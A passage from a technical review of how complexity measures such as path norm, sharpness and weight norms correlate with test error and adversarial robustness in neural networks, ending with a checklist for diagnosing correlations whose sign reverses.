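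Another test scrambled the pixels of 10,000 MNIST training images and the test images in different ways, so the networks could learn almost nothing useful. Guessing gives an error of about 50% in this version of the task.

| Network and optimiser | Test error, original images | Path norm, original images | Test error, scrambled images | Path norm, scrambled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD | 3.3% | 0.080 | 49.7% | 0.124 |
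| Fully connected, Adam | 3.4% | 0.173 | 49.2% | 5.736 |
| ResNet-50, SGD | 2.2% | 2,980 | 46.0% | 117 |
| ResNet-50, Adam | 1.6% | 0.173 | 43.7% | 0.081 |

The path norm rose with the error in the fully connected networks but fell in the ResNets. These networks were saved at the point with the best cross-entropy. When Zhang and Louis instead saved the ResNet trained with Adam at its best accuracy, its path norm rose from 0.022 to 0.084. They report no spread for these figures, so the smaller differences may be noise, but on the original images the ResNet's path norm was about 17,000 times larger with SGD than with Adam.

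This can also happen in linear regression, which is a simpler case. When many weight vectors fit the data, different training methods tend to find solutions with different properties. Suppose a method finds the solution with the smallest p-norm, where p is between 1 and 2. Zhang and Louis cite their earlier result that, as the amount of data grows, the r-norm of this solution keeps changing in one direction if r < 2(p − 1) and levels off if r > 2(p − 1). With r = 1, it keeps changing if p = 2 but levels off if p = 1.25, so the same norm can show different trends on the same data. They suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in ResNet-50.

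### How much does a measure vary at equal test error?

Zhang and Louis also propose a score for this instability. Take all pairs of trained networks whose test errors differ by at most δ. For a measure with values C₁ and C₂ in a pair, the score is

median of |log C₁ − log C₂|.

A score of 0.69 means that the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks with nearly the same test error. The table gives the median score for δ = 1 percentage point over six groups of networks, one for each pairing of three architectures with two datasets, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. Within each group, the networks vary in learning rate, optimiser and stopping rule, with eight random seeds per combination.

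| Measure | Spread score | Typical factor between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 |
| Frobenius-to-spectral measure | 0.135 | 1.14 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 |
| Parameter norm | 0.895 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 46.1 | about 10^20 |
| Product of spectral norms over margin | 65.3 | about 10^28 |

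The path norm varied much more between networks with different settings than between networks that differed only in their random seed. The amount of variation also depended on the architecture and dataset, with a typical factor of 1.3 for Network in Network on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST. Dividing the path norm by the margin lowered its median score only slightly, to 0.945.

The spread score does not show how well a measure ranks networks. Squaring a measure doubles its spread score but leaves Kendall's τ unchanged. The products' huge scores also partly reflect the number of layers. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the spectral product's score of 53.7 corresponds to a factor of about 2.9 per layer. A low score doesn't mean a measure ranks networks well either, since the parameter count has a perfect score of 0 but cannot distinguish between networks of the same architecture.

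### Is sensitivity to the optimiser a fault?

This variation may not be a weakness. The optimiser helps determine which function the network learns, so a useful measure should respond to the choice of optimiser. Otherwise, it could miss real differences between training methods.

Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the function changes in a way that matters, but they object to measures that change a lot while the predictions and test error stay nearly the same. They therefore recommend either comparing optimisers at matching points in training, such as when each network first classifies every training image correctly, or rescaling the weights without changing the function.

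The reply is convincing for the scale experiment, where the theorem guarantees identical functions. It is less convincing for the spread score, which matches networks only by clean test error. Networks with the same clean error can differ in robustness, and some of a measure's variation might reflect that difference. Matching networks by robust accuracy as well would be better for studying robustness.

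There is evidence that optimisers affect robustness. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) reports that networks trained with SGD had smaller upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants than those trained with the adaptive methods Adam or RMSProp. This held for every dataset and architecture tested, and the smaller bounds accompanied better robustness. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) also found much higher Lipschitz bounds with Adam, in a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. The difference remained after accounting for Adam's faster training.

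*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives a theoretical example in which SGD and an adaptive method learn from the same data. As the number of examples grows, the SGD solution withstands changes to the input approaching 1 in L2 norm and ¼ in L∞ norm. The adaptive solution puts weight on more and more input dimensions, which makes it less robust.

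These results suggest that two measures could correlate with robustness in opposite directions across a mixture of SGD and Adam networks. Adam gave much smaller path norms than SGD in Zhang and Louis's ResNets at a learning rate of 0.01, but larger Lipschitz bounds in the other experiments. If the SGD networks in the mixture were more robust, robust accuracy would correlate positively with the path norm and negatively with the Lipschitz bound. This is a conjecture, because the two measures were taken on different networks.

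Zhang and Louis prefer a measure based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. It correctly ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty, whereas one of the more stable PAC-Bayes measures gave all three nearly the same value. But because it depends only on the architecture and the data, it cannot predict which of two training methods gives a more robust network. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this limitation for differences between optimisers.

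### Does using more of the spectrum help?

Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, found that the optimiser also matters for measures based on the curvature of the loss. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. With AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, sharper solutions tended to have much smaller gaps between training and test loss. Sharpness was not a reliable predictor with the other optimisers either.

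The proposed measure uses the curvature in all directions instead of only the direction where it is largest. For each direction, it takes the logarithm of the factor by which an update stretches or shrinks a small change in the weights. It then adds these values from largest to smallest for as long as the total stays at or above zero. If the values are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, the first two add up to 0.2, and adding the third would make the total negative. The measure is the number of values added plus their total divided by the size of the next value, so here it is 2 + 0.2/0.5 = 2.4. This is roughly the number of dimensions that the training process continues to explore.

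This measure had the most consistent positive correlations with the loss gap across SGD, SGD with momentum and AdamW, which suggests that some sign changes come from summarising the whole curvature spectrum by its largest value. But the measure requires the training data and an estimate of the full spectrum, and Tuci and colleagues did not test it under adversarial attack.

One can test whether the optimiser explains a reversal by computing the correlation separately for each optimiser, using networks with similar training losses. If the separate correlations all have the same sign and the pooled correlation has the opposite sign, differences between the optimisers' average results caused the reversal. If the separate correlations differ in sign, the measure's relation to robustness depends on the optimiser.

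### The settings that vary most can determine the sign

A similar problem can arise when every network has the same optimiser. Suppose that two training settings each affect both the norm and robust accuracy, and that a researcher varies them independently. If the effects are linear, the covariance between the norm and robust accuracy, which has the same sign as their linear correlation, is

a₁b₁V₁ + a₂b₂V₂.

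Here a_i is the effect of setting i on the norm, b_i is its effect on robust accuracy, and V_i is the variance of the setting across the networks.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one extra unit of training time raises the norm by 2 and lowers robust accuracy by 1 point, while one extra unit of attack strength during training raises the norm by 1 and robust accuracy by 3 points. If the two settings vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the covariance between norm and robust accuracy is −2 + 3 = +1. Doubling the spread of training times raises their variance to 4, and the covariance becomes −8 + 3 = −5. The correlation changes sign even though the effects of both settings stay the same.

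Simpson's paradox is a special case. Jiang and colleagues' distance from initialisation measure is a real example of a shift in the balance between settings. Its pooled correlation changed sign between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the sharpness of networks with the same architecture and training set, so differences in size or data could not explain the results. Sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. A higher learning rate went with better generalisation in some experiments and worse generalisation in others, so the sign of the correlation between sharpness and generalisation changed too. In several cases, sharper networks had lower error on images from a different source than the training set.

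Differences in the starting point can weaken a correlation without reversing it. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) compared networks fine-tuned from checkpoints pre-trained with different learning rates, after adjusting all results to the same training loss. Sharper networks tended to have higher test error, both overall and among networks from the same checkpoint. But networks from two of the checkpoints differed in sharpness by almost a factor of two at similar test errors, so sharpness was a poor guide for comparing networks from different checkpoints.

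Researchers can test for this cause by computing ψ, the correlation when only one setting varies, for every setting in both studies. If each ψ has the same sign in both studies but the pooled correlations differ, the studies probably varied their settings by different amounts. Limiting both to the same range and mix of settings should then remove most of the difference.

### The relation can bend

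Some measures have an intermediate best value, and weight decay in adversarial training shows how this can happen. Xiao and colleagues found that adding weight decay reduced both the Frobenius norms and the robust generalisation gap. But as they raised the decay from 0.001 to 0.009, the networks fitted the attacked training images progressively worse. At 0.009 the network learned nothing, with training and test errors both at 90%.

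The reported gap between training and test error is smallest at a weight decay between 0.003 and 0.007 and may rise slightly after that. This is hard to reconcile with the result at 0.009, where equal training and test errors imply a gap of about zero. The shape of the curve at high weight decay is therefore uncertain, but the trade-off between fitting the training images and generalising is clear.

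The sign of the correlation between weight norms and robust accuracy depends on whether a study covers weight decay values below or above the one that gives the best robust accuracy. Most of the experiments used a weight decay of 0.0005 because it gave the best robust accuracy. With less weight decay, the norms would be larger and robust accuracy lower, so the correlation would be negative. With much more, both the norms and robust accuracy fall, so the correlation is positive.

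The size or type of model can have a similar effect. *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) notes that earlier studies found the harm from an attack first increased and then decreased as models became more complex, and analyses this theoretically for a few kinds of model.

Suppose that six invented networks follow the rule

robust accuracy = 50 − 0.1 · (norm − 19)².

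| Norm | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 41.9% |
| 14 | 47.5% |
| 18 | 49.9% |
| 22 | 49.1% |
| 26 | 45.1% |
| 30 | 37.9% |

The correlation would be +1 in a study of the three networks with the smallest norms and −1 in a study of the other three. Across all six, τ is −0.2, which suggests that the norm is nearly useless as a predictor even though it determines robust accuracy exactly.

A scatter plot would show the bend. With noisier data, one can sort the networks by the measure and compute τ separately in the lower, middle and upper thirds. A steady change in τ from positive to negative suggests a peak, and the reverse suggests a trough. Several random seeds per setting help, because the differences within each third are smaller and noise can easily hide them.

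### How to diagnose a reversed sign

Several of these causes can be present at once, so it helps to check each one, starting with those that don't require training new networks.

1. Check whether the difference could be due to chance. If a measure has no relation to the target, τ across k independent networks has a standard deviation of √(2(2k + 5)/(9k(k − 1))), ignoring ties. This is about 0.13 for 30 networks and 0.04 for 300. Values of +0.1 and −0.1 from two sets of 30 networks therefore need no further explanation.
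2. Use the same target and attack for both sets. Record accuracy on attacked training images, robust accuracy and the gap between them. If the signs agree once the target is the same, the original studies were answering different questions.
3. Separate standard from adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained networks, also check for any that failed to fit the attacked training images, because their small gaps can be misleading.
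4. Rescale the weights in ways that leave the function unchanged, then compute the measure again. If this removes the reversal, use a measure that does not depend on scale or bring all the networks to a common scale first.
5. Compute ψ for each setting in each set. If the signs of ψ match, compare the ranges of the settings and repeat the pooled analysis on the part that both sets cover.
6. If ψ for a setting changes sign, split the networks by optimiser and match them by training loss. For adversarially trained networks, this should be the loss on attacked images.
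7. Look for a bend by plotting the target against the measure and comparing the lower, middle and upper thirds. If one set covers only a narrow range, train a few networks outside it.
8. To find out whether the measure itself affects robustness, change it directly while keeping the other settings fixed, as Barsbey and colleagues did when they concentrated the weights at a fixed Frobenius norm. Even then, the change may affect other properties of the network, so measure those too.
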